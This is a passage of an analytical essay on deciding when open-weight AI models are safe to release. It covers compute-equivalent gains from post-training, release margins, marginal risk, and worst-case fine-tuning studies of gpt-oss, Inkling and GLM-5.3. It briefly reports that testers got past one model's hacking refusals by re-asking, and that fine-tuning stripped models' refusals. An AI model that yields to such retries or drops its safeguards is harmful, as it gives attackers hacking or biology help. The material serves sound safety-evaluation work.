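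On one group of questions, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On another group, its CEG was only above 7, and it gained nothing in translation, although it could call a translation tool. Orca's CEG is less certain because OpenAI has not published the training compute of ChatGPT, which Orca roughly matched. Davidson and colleagues used the middle of a range from 4 to 24 times Orca's training compute.

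InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, has the largest and least reliable figure. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations improved results more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and reinforcement learning on human preferences then improved them more than a 130-fold increase. Multiplying these gives 3,900. But the largest GPT-3 was only about 130 times the size of the smallest in the comparison, so no pair of models could have shown a gain of 3,900 directly. The raters also judged the same quality that the training had optimised, and InstructGPT did not improve on many ordinary language tests.

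### From a gain to a margin

Davidson and colleagues concluded that an evaluator should test a model with the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound, because later enhancements will raise the model's capability. A developer should therefore restrict a model at a capability level somewhat below the one it considers dangerous. They call this gap a safety buffer, and it serves the same purpose as a release margin.

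The paper doesn't specify how wide the buffer should be. Its example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a danger threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. The paper adds that developers who monitor requests to a hosted model may need a smaller buffer. This reduction doesn't apply to open-weight developers.

The CEG offers a way to put a number on the gap. Let *C* be the compute behind the model and *C*_L the compute at which a plain model from the same family would reach the dangerous level. The model's distance from danger is then *C*_L / *C*, and the margin holds while

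combined CEG of everything people add later < *C*_L / *C*.

A model tenfold below the dangerous level loses the whole distance to a single enhancement worth 10, such as Orca's explanations in 2023.

Two enhancements that are each equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute are harder to judge. If their gains multiply, the pair is equivalent to a 25-fold increase, which exceeds the tenfold margin. If they correct the same mistakes, the pair may be worth little more than a fivefold increase, which is within the margin. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns, but few of the papers they used had reported results for enhancements both separately and combined.

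Newer evidence hints that the gains from separate enhancements overlap. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) collected reinforcement-learning runs that different groups had released for the same two small base models, eight runs for one and ten for the other. Independent runs tended to improve on the same problems. This gives some reason to doubt that a second run would multiply the gain of the first, but all of these runs used broadly similar training. A search tool and a reasoning recipe probably overlap much less. Multiplying the gains is the cautious assumption, but it soon gives implausible totals, since five enhancements that are each equivalent to 10 times the training compute would together be equivalent to 100,000 times.

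### Turning years into a multiple

To allow for methods that nobody has invented yet, we need a growth rate, and the usual one comes from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the document that set out when the company would tighten its safeguards. According to the blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the footnote put annual growth at a factor of 4.2 for training compute in leading models, 2.8 for better algorithms, and 3 for post-training enhancements, with the last figure labelled an "informal estimate". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) used the same threefold rate and compounded it over the 2.75 years between the announcements of GPT-3 and GPT-4, which gave a factor of roughly 20, "with wide uncertainty".

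If the multiple grows by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches *gᵗ* after *t* years, and a margin of *K* lasts log *K* / log *g* years. At threefold growth a year, a tenfold margin lasts 2.1 years. For illustration only, the last column below assumes that plain models of some family become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations.

| Years to cover | Multiple at threefold a year | Most compute the released model could have |
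|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 27 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 243 | 4.1 × 10²³ |

The five-year limit is not far above the 3.1 × 10²³ training operations that Davidson and colleagues give for GPT-3, a 2020 model, so a developer who took the table literally would release very few models.

The estimate isn't strong enough to rely on that heavily. It describes the field's leading models, which had new pretraining as well as each year's new methods, and nobody has shown that one fixed set of weights keeps gaining threefold every year. Past releases seem to have improved in jumps followed by flat stretches. If a tenfold jump came in the second month, a threefold margin meant to cover the first year would fail, even if there were no further gains for two years and the average matched the estimate.

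Anthropic used other criteria to schedule its own tests. Its 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment once a model had gained fourfold in "effective compute", a measure that combines raw compute with better algorithms, or once six months of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for these methods because it had no metric for their effect. At threefold a year, six months would bring only a 1.7-fold gain. The policy also left headroom in case somebody stole a model and improved it, though Anthropic conceded that such effects were "very difficult" to estimate. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. In any case, retesting every six months is useful only for a hosted model.

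In a comment under *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a reader tentatively suggests that the company's buffer was meant to cover at least a sixfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grew threefold a year, a sixfold buffer would last about twenty months.

### Where the conversion breaks down

Davidson and colleagues' figures are mostly lower bounds, but they come from favorable cases. For each test, they generally kept the pair of models that gave the highest CEG, and their table reports the tests on which a method did well. The inventors of a method also tend to publish the tests that show it at its best. So "above 20" means at least 20 on a test where the method worked, and may be far too high for the skill a release committee cares about.

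The estimate for chain of thought depends heavily on which models are used. The figure above 9 came from Google's PaLM models. The largest of these had too little training for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and the prompt look more valuable. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with another model family, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model scored below the smaller one, and the formula gave a meaningless 0.05.

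A second problem appears when the enhanced score approaches the top of the curve for plain models. Suppose the plain score follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as a capability boundary, with floor *y*₀, height *L* and steepness *β*. Then

log₁₀ CEG = [logit(*u*₁) − logit(*u*₀)] / *β*, where *u* = (*p* − *y*₀) / *L* and logit(*u*) = ln(*u* / (1 − *u*)).

Suppose a plain model scores 0.40 on a hypothetical test with a floor of 0, a ceiling of 0.80 and *β* = 1. An enhancement that raises the score to 0.60 has a CEG of 13. At 0.70 the CEG is 88, and at 0.78 it is about 4,600. At 0.80 the CEG is undefined, because no amount of compute would get a plain model to that score. Going from 0.70 to 0.78 multiplies the CEG by about fifty, but it would be odd to conclude that the model had become fifty times more capable. Davidson and colleagues had this problem with Minerva, whose fitted CEG on the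 MATH test reached 1.2 million with majority voting. They thought some of these estimates were implausibly high and reported a bound of 2,000 instead.

Something similar happens with the Llama derivatives of 2025. Meta pretrained its 8B, 70B and 405B models on roughly the same amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens, so their compute is nearly proportional to their size. DeepSeek's 8B derivative scored 89.1% on MATH-500, while the plain 405B model, pretrained with about 50 times the compute of the 8B model, scored 69.6%. The CEG is therefore above 50. But the plain 70B model, which had newer post-training, scored higher than the 405B model, at 73.8%. No plain Llama came near 89%, so the figure of 50 reflects only the size of the largest model Meta built.

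On GPQA Diamond, the same derivative scored 49.0%, just below the plain 70B model's 50.5%, so its CEG is a little under 9. On IFEval, it scored worse than the 8B model it came from, so its CEG is below 1. A developer can't pick one of these three numbers as the gain from distillation and apply it to biology or hacking.

Some enhancements let a model do things that no plain model can do, such as operating laboratory equipment. A CEG is meaningless in these cases because there is no plain model to compare with in the third step. Larger models also often gain more from an enhancement, so a CEG measured on a small model may be too low for the larger model a developer wants to release.

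### Estimates for reasoning training

Davidson and colleagues wrote before reasoning models existed, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, applied the method to these models in mid-2025. Its *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's older models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate was about 9 times GPT-4o's actual pretraining compute. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, including two versions of Claude, estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with about 10 in the middle.

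So one class of recipe, unknown to the public when many 2024 models came out, brought about three years of Davidson-style improvement at once if the usual rate is about twofold a year, or two years of it at Anthropic's rate of threefold a year. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models barely improved at writing fiction or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Scores on most of the other benchmarks rose by more than five points.

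The estimate depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built from. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 descends from GPT-4o, and the Claude figure assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Epoch AI couldn't produce a figure for Qwen or DeepSeek, the open families that matter most here, because it had too few data points. DeepSeek had also partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1, so V3 doesn't cleanly show performance before reasoning training. A commenter on *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* points out that newer closed models have no accurate compute figures, so the baseline relies on GPT-2 to GPT-4.

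Epoch AI inferred from the Claude models that about half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the training and half from longer thinking, which raised the number of tokens per answer 10 to 20 times. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* attributes the larger share to longer thinking. The split matters to a company that answers millions of requests, but a release margin has to cover both halves, because somebody who needs one working exploit can pay twenty times the usual price for an answer.

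Since the 2023 study, reasoning training has also changed how much compute post-training uses relative to pretraining. Until about September 2024, most language models received 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites an estimate of 6 × 10²³ operations for R1's reasoning training, about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. But DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Qwen2.5-32B still took well under 1% of the compute used to pretrain Qwen2.5-32B.

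Some estimates put yearly progress far above threefold. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Commenters object that later models' scores are more contaminated and that those models are tuned more to the benchmarks. Even a correct figure would include gains from better pretraining, so it doesn't belong in a release margin.

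### Reading the margin off a boundary instead

A capability boundary gives an allowance directly in points, as the gap between a model's score and the boundary. It doesn't require the curve for plain models, which is the weakest part of the conversion. Zhang and colleagues found that official base models often scored lower as compute rose, whereas the upper edge of post-trained scores rose with compute much more consistently. On later models, the boundary's coverage error averaged 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a single cut-off that ignored compute.

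The boundary needs many derivatives scored on the same test, so it can be used for public tests of mathematics, knowledge or instruction-following, and for recipes already in circulation. Nobody has run a restricted biology test on thousands of models. Building a boundary for one would take less testing than that suggests, because Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the full evaluation budget, and with 5% on GPQA and MuSR. They chose models spread across the range of compute and favoured those that would best determine the curve.

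The CEG suits a developer that has trained several sizes of one model family on the same data. The developer can run the dangerous-skill test on every size, apply one enhancement to the smaller models, and see which unenhanced model each now matches. The result is usable if the enhanced scores fall within the range of the unenhanced ones and the unenhanced scores rise clearly with size. If an enhanced score falls outside that range, the developer should report the bound and the raw scores rather than extend the curve. For agents, where an unenhanced model scores zero, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent program with another.

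A developer can use both the boundary for known recipes and a yearly multiple for unknown ones, as long as it counts each gain only once. For example, if it has already trained a model to reason at length, it does not need to add a second tenfold allowance for reasoning training.

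## When newer open models overtake an old release

At threefold growth a year, a margin meant to last five years has to cover a 243-fold gain. One objection to planning that far ahead is that someone who wants to misuse an open model in 2031 won't choose one from 2026, because better ones will be free to download. On this view, only the growth in the first few months matters, before misusers move to another model.

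The objection depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

### How to assess marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, compared open models with closed models and with older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

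1. Specify the threat, meaning who would do what with the model.
2. Work out the risk that exists without open models.
3. Work out which defences exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what the open model adds.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

If a search engine finds a recipe in a minute, the fourth step comes out near zero, however fluently the model recites it.

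In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams. Most studies had not established how much risk open models added. The studies also covered different steps and made different assumptions, which helps explain why researchers disagreed so sharply. Models have improved greatly since then, but Casper and colleagues still call it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

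### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table shows the top score over time among models Epoch lists as open-weight, based on its May 2026 data.

| Leading open model | Developer | Released | ECI | Days until a higher open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May update | DeepSeek | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 58 |
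| Qwen3-235B, July update | Alibaba | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | |

The first four models led for less than three months on average. (GLM-5.1, which the data don't classify as open or closed, scored 149.9 in early April.) The error ranges are about nine to eleven points wide, so any single change at the top may not be real, but Kimi K2.6's whole range lies just above R1's.

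OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b never led at all. It scored 140.8, and Alibaba had published the stronger Qwen3-235B update eleven days earlier.

The lead has changed even faster in hacking. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out in June 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat it within weeks, according to The Decoder. By October, GLM-5.3 was first on the cyber index in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

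Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the lag at three months and 7 points.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

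The lag may not keep shrinking. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Epoch AI's October figure for the lag in hacking was six to seven months. Interconnects adds that such comparisons run models in simple set-ups instead of the agent programs they were trained in. Still, all of these measurements put the lag at months, which is much shorter than the years a downloaded file lasts.

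### The overtaking condition

Let *O*(*t*) be the other open models available at time *t*, leaving out derivatives of the old release *W*. With *C* as the best performance that someone with budget *B* can obtain, the old release adds risk at time *t* only if

*C*(*W*, *t*, *B*) > the maximum of *C*(*V*, *t*, *B*) over all models *V* in *O*(*t*).

An old release adds danger only if the best result obtainable from its weights exceeds both the dangerous level *L* and the best result obtainable from every other open model.

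When you compare an old release with newer open models, it's easy to forget to exclude the old release's own derivatives. Two of the five leaders in the table, R1's May update and V3.2, were built on the V3 base that DeepSeek published in December 2024. A year after that release, V3's original scores were far behind, but V3.2 was the best open model. Anyone who counted V3.2 as a competitor would have wrongly concluded that V3 no longer mattered.

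GLM-5.3 is a similar case. Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) reports that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with far more post-training. By Z.ai's own figures, repeated in van Weelie's *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3* (2026), the extra post-training raised the score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 from 4.6% to 28.3%. Few outsiders could have paid for such a run, but anyone with the GLM-5.2 weights and a budget as large as Z.ai's could have achieved much of the same improvement.

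### An example with two curves

Suppose a test of some dangerous skill runs from 0 to 100 and the dangerous level is 60. A developer publishes a model that scores 50 and gains quickly at first, then more slowly. The best of the other open models starts at 44 and rises steadily as new ones come out. With *t* in months:

- old release: 65 − 15 · e^(−*t*/6)
- best other open model: 44 + 1.5*t*

| Month | Old release | Best other open model |
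|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 55.9 | 48.5 |
| 6 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| 9 | 61.7 | 57.5 |
| 12 | 63.0 | 62.0 |
| 15 | 63.8 | 66.5 |

The old release reaches 60, the level at which a model can give dangerous help, after 6.6 months. Newer open models reach it after 10.7 months, so for about four months only the old release can give such help. The newer models overtake the old release after 12.8 months, and it adds no further danger after that.

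A developer who ignored the other models would want a margin of 15 points, the most the weights can ever gain. If the developer takes them into account, the model needs to stay below 60 only until month 10.7, by which time it will have gained 12.5 points. The overtaking argument is correct here, but it reduces the margin by only 2.5 points because most of the growth comes early.

The argument is much stronger when growth comes late. If a new recipe added 15 points to the old weights in month 24, they would reach 79.7, but other open models would already be at 80 and would probably gain from the same recipe. The argument is also strong for a model that was never ahead. If the other models had also started at 50, they would have reached 60 at almost the same time as the old release, so publishing it would have brought the danger forward by only a couple of days.

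### Relying on other companies to keep releasing

Suppose the other developers stop publishing in month 8, when their best model is at 56. The old release passes 60 on its own before then and remains the most dangerous open model indefinitely. A developer who had cut the margin to 12.5 points would have relied on other companies' plans, which it could not enforce.

Three Chinese companies made all five leaders in the first table, so a change of policy in one country could end the turnover. Individual companies can also withhold or delay weights. Alibaba led in July 2025, but that September it offered its larger Qwen3-Max only through an API. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety testing before publishing them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A worse test result could have led it to withhold them permanently.

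Newer models can also be better in general but worse at the skill that matters. If developers start to filter virology out of their training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, an unfiltered model from 2026 could remain the most helpful open model for work with a pathogen for years, even as it falls far behind at everything else. The more careful later developers are, the longer that lead would last, and ECI would not show it.

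People have little reason to stay with an old model just to avoid a newer one's refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block exploit development at all.

The comparison also has to use the same budget for both models. Kimi K2.6 doesn't replace a small model for someone with one gaming card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that run on consumer hardware matched the leading models from a year or less earlier, so people with cheap machines also get replacements, but on a different schedule. People may also stay with an older model because they know its tools, even when a better model is available, as many Stable Diffusion 1.5 users did.

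Some old releases add to the ability of the models that replace them. For example, developers trained newer models on the outputs of R1 and QwQ-32B. The right comparison is therefore with the models that would have existed without the release, which nobody can observe.

### Harm before the overtaking

In the example, publishing the model brought the danger forward by four months, and harm done in those months can be permanent. The release of a better model doesn't undo a data theft or end a pandemic.

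Four months also matter to defenders. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems before attackers get similar ability without safeguards. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. With another four months, defenders might have shortened the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would make the same ability less useful to attackers.

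### Small steps that add up

A rule could allow a release if the model scored no more than 4 ECI points above the best open model already available. Each new leader in the table would have passed, since the steps were 3.6, 0.7, 1.8 and 3.4 points. Together they come to 9.4 points in eleven months, which is more than the gap between open and closed models. If a dangerous level lay in that range, developers could have crossed it while all following the rule.

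A marginal test compares each release with a baseline set by earlier releases. Each release raises that baseline, so the test limits the size of individual steps but not their total. The least careful developer can therefore set the baseline for everyone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. After that, the second company can truthfully say that its own release would add little.

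A fixed limit avoids this. Tse and colleagues use "red lines" for outcomes that are unacceptable whatever other models can do, and argue for more conservative pre-release triggers for open models than for closed ones. The drawback is that a developer may hold back a model that would have added no further danger. I think a committee needs both the fixed limit, to decide whether there is a danger, and the marginal comparison, to judge how much one company's restraint would achieve.

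### The 2026 dispute

Kimi K3's near-frontier performance prompted public argument about these questions in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter against restrictions. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories that day. More than 70 had signed within three days, and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

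The signatories acknowledge that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers will find flaws that one company would miss. They also say that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices. (Many of them sell chips, cloud computing or services built on open models, though OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, signed too.)

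Their argument is weakest on timing. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but by the time somebody demonstrates harm from an open model, it is too late to withdraw the model.

Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese models, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks, and accepted that this would work only if China took part. He also doubted that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted to resolve the question with pre-release tests, though these can't determine how much capability a model will gain later.

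His other proposals were tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. If they worked, they would probably slow the Chinese releases that now replace older open models so quickly. A model published today would then stay the best one available for longer, so its developer would need a wider margin.

Signing the letter did not commit a company to opening everything. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

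In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that they would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if no such model were open and closed ones had good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He put the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. Exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 takes about 0.33%, or worse pandemics. He calls the estimate quite uncertain.

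Greenblatt estimates that damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are worth as much. He still thinks such releases are probably beneficial overall, because he sees a roughly 30% chance that AI systems will take over. Open weights help outside researchers work on preventing a takeover and make the public more aware of the danger. He would therefore not campaign for or against these releases. His view would change for models that could greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help.

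The conclusion depends on that 30%. Someone who thinks a takeover is far less likely can accept every other number and reach the opposite conclusion. Someone who expects companies to give safety researchers full access to closed models can also reach it. Greenblatt agrees that such access would make open weights much less valuable.

His figure of 100,000 deaths is also for having any such models open at all, so it can't be assigned to a single release. If five developers each released one in the same year, the last four could each show that their own model had added almost no risk, but the expected deaths would still be at least that high.

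## Testing the worst case before release and setting the margin

A release committee should fix its limit before it looks at anyone else's model, so that earlier releases can't push the limit up. The whole decision takes six steps:

1. Choose the harm, and the test score at which a model would make that harm much easier to cause. This score is the dangerous level, *L*.
2. Choose how long the decision has to hold.
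3. Fine-tune the model for that harm as hard as the budget allows, with its refusals removed and tools connected. The best score is the measured worst case, *M*.
4. Estimate how many points other people could add within the chosen period. This is the release margin, *G*.
5. Compare the model with the open models available now and with those likely to appear during the period.
6. Publish if *M* + *G* < *L*. If the sum is higher, use the comparison to judge how much holding the model back would achieve.

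The committee should write down its answers to the first two steps before anyone sees a score, because people who already know that their model scored 48 can easily find reasons to set the limit at 50.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The main precedent for the third step is OpenAI's study before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good reinforcement-learning software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could do a lot of extra post-training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training software.

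For biology, the data for the web-browsing training included laboratory procedures into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors. The researchers added these because, in early tests, the model trailed human experts most at finding such errors. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges and blocked websites that had published the solutions.

The table gives the results for the fine-tuned models, mostly from OpenAI's model card.

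| Test | Mark for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Above the mark |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how, multiple choice | 63% (strong individual expert), 80% (experts' most common answer) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published procedures | 42% (median expert), 54% (higher expert mark) | Below both |
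| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (strong individual expert) | Below |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | o3's score | 3 points lower |
| Five simulated networks to break into | A professional could probably solve all five | None solved unaided |

OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level for biology, at which a model gives novices real help in creating a known biological threat. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points above the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

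Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out during the study. On most of the biology tests, some other open model scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. The researchers had not fine-tuned these rivals, so the rivals' worst cases were probably higher than their scores suggest. This makes the comparison less reassuring about open models in general but more reassuring about gpt-oss, because its advantage over equally well-trained rivals would have been even smaller.

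The hacking training hardly helped, raising scores on professional challenges by less than the margin of error. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model had never refused these tasks, and the browser supplied useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach.

The researchers also estimated what an attacker could gain by simply trying again. They fitted the success rate over *k* attempts with

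pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α),

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for attempts that repeat the same mistakes. If α were 0.5, for instance, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. By this estimate, solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts each. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machine could afford that, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

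Based on these results, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group placed gpt-oss-120b below High in both fields, and Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add slightly to open models' biology capabilities but would not significantly advance them.

### How much room was left

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the margin behind this decision, because OpenAI published its measured worst case but not the level at which a model counts as High. METR, an AI evaluation organisation that reviewed the study's methods, twice asked for clear criteria (METR, 2025). OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them.

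The margin in biology was probably small, because according to METR, o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. Much of the decision therefore depended on the fourth, ProtocolQA. An earlier version of that test had overestimated models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. One outside reviewer advised dropping ProtocolQA because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, saying that nothing else gave the same signal.

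The launch schedule also limited the review. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and by its own count it adopted 9 of METR's 17. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request, but says the edit did not change its conclusions.

The study left out better-resourced modifiers, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. This is a serious omission, since companies produced many of the largest gains on record. It may also be inconsistent with the attacker's seven-figure budget. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, extending gpt-oss-120b's original training by a quarter would cost just over $1 million. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining,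 for example on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, could add more capability than their reinforcement learning did.

The study also could not include teachers and methods that did not exist yet. OpenAI's own models went from 27% on capture-the-flag challenges with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. In December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI had warned that coming models would probably reach High in hacking.

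These scores show how much better the possible teachers became within three months of the release, but they come from closed models, so they aren't evidence that anyone improved gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, which didn't help. Repeating that experiment with a 2026 teacher would show whether the weak result came from the teacher or from the weights.

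### Inkling and GLM-5.3

Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in the summer of 2026 and explained the decision in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge, general misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and sound across 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Among them, FAR.AI looked for dangerous biological, chemical and hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

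Thinking Machines then fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the dangerous-skill tests again. The altered models gave no new help and scored about as well as other open models. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models posed.

As described, this test was weaker than OpenAI's. It removed the models' refusals but did not train them to be better at biology or hacking, so it measured what the models could already do rather than what a determined group could train them to do. The post also gives no scores and no allowance for later gains in capability. Thinking Machines based its decision mainly on a comparison with other open models, though it says such a comparison isn't sufficient and that it also considered whether image input or easy customisation would make harmful skills easier to use. It expects to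 need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3 in stages because it could be misused. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai employs three of the eight contributors to their framework, so this is partly the company's account of itself. The account includes neither scores nor the result that would have stopped the release.

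The two-week delay before publication gave skilled testers enough time to correct a poor estimate of *M*, but not to learn much about *G*, because new kinds of training recipe have appeared years apart. The staged release also gave selected defenders a short head start on attackers, which is a different benefit from a margin.

### What the written rules ask for

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one. They recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do by fine-tuning it.

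They don't specify how much lower the threshold should be. Instead, a committee weighs the model's capability, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which they could run it against society's ability to absorb the harm. Two careful committees given the same test scores could therefore reach opposite decisions. This is frustrating but hard to improve on, because the evidence on post-release growth doesn't yet support lowering the threshold by the same amount for every model.

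The framework sorts the results into three zones. In the green zone, a developer can publish the model because the risk stays acceptable even if somebody maliciously fine-tunes it. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages access, and in the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

The framework reserves the most intensive testing for models that exceed the closed frontier and recommends lighter measures for models well below it. This could weaken the rest of the framework, because once the closed frontier is far above a dangerous level, a model can be well below the frontier and still be dangerous. A developer should choose the depth of testing by the model's distance to *L* and use its distance to the frontier only to judge marginal risk.

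Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, calls for evaluators to estimate the upper bound of risk by eliciting as much capability from the model as they can. They test the model with the agent programs and tools available in the planned deployment and consider how people might enhance it. For an open release, the available tools should mean any that someone could attach. Meta also compares each model with similar models, both its own and other companies'.

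Meta says it will update a model's risk report when the model moves from closed access to open release, and publish a new report when it adds tools, agent programs or input types that materially increase dangerous capability. These are sensible triggers for a model that Meta controls, but after an open release other people make the additions. The list of tools, agent programs and input types is more useful before release, as a set of additions to test.

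Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a severe risk is acceptable, and to allow for capability gains after the assessment and for tests that failed to draw out everything a model could do. Each company decides how wide the margin should be. According to Tse and colleagues, providers of open models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable models, are also expected under the code to run adversarial tests and report serious incidents.

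### A worked decision

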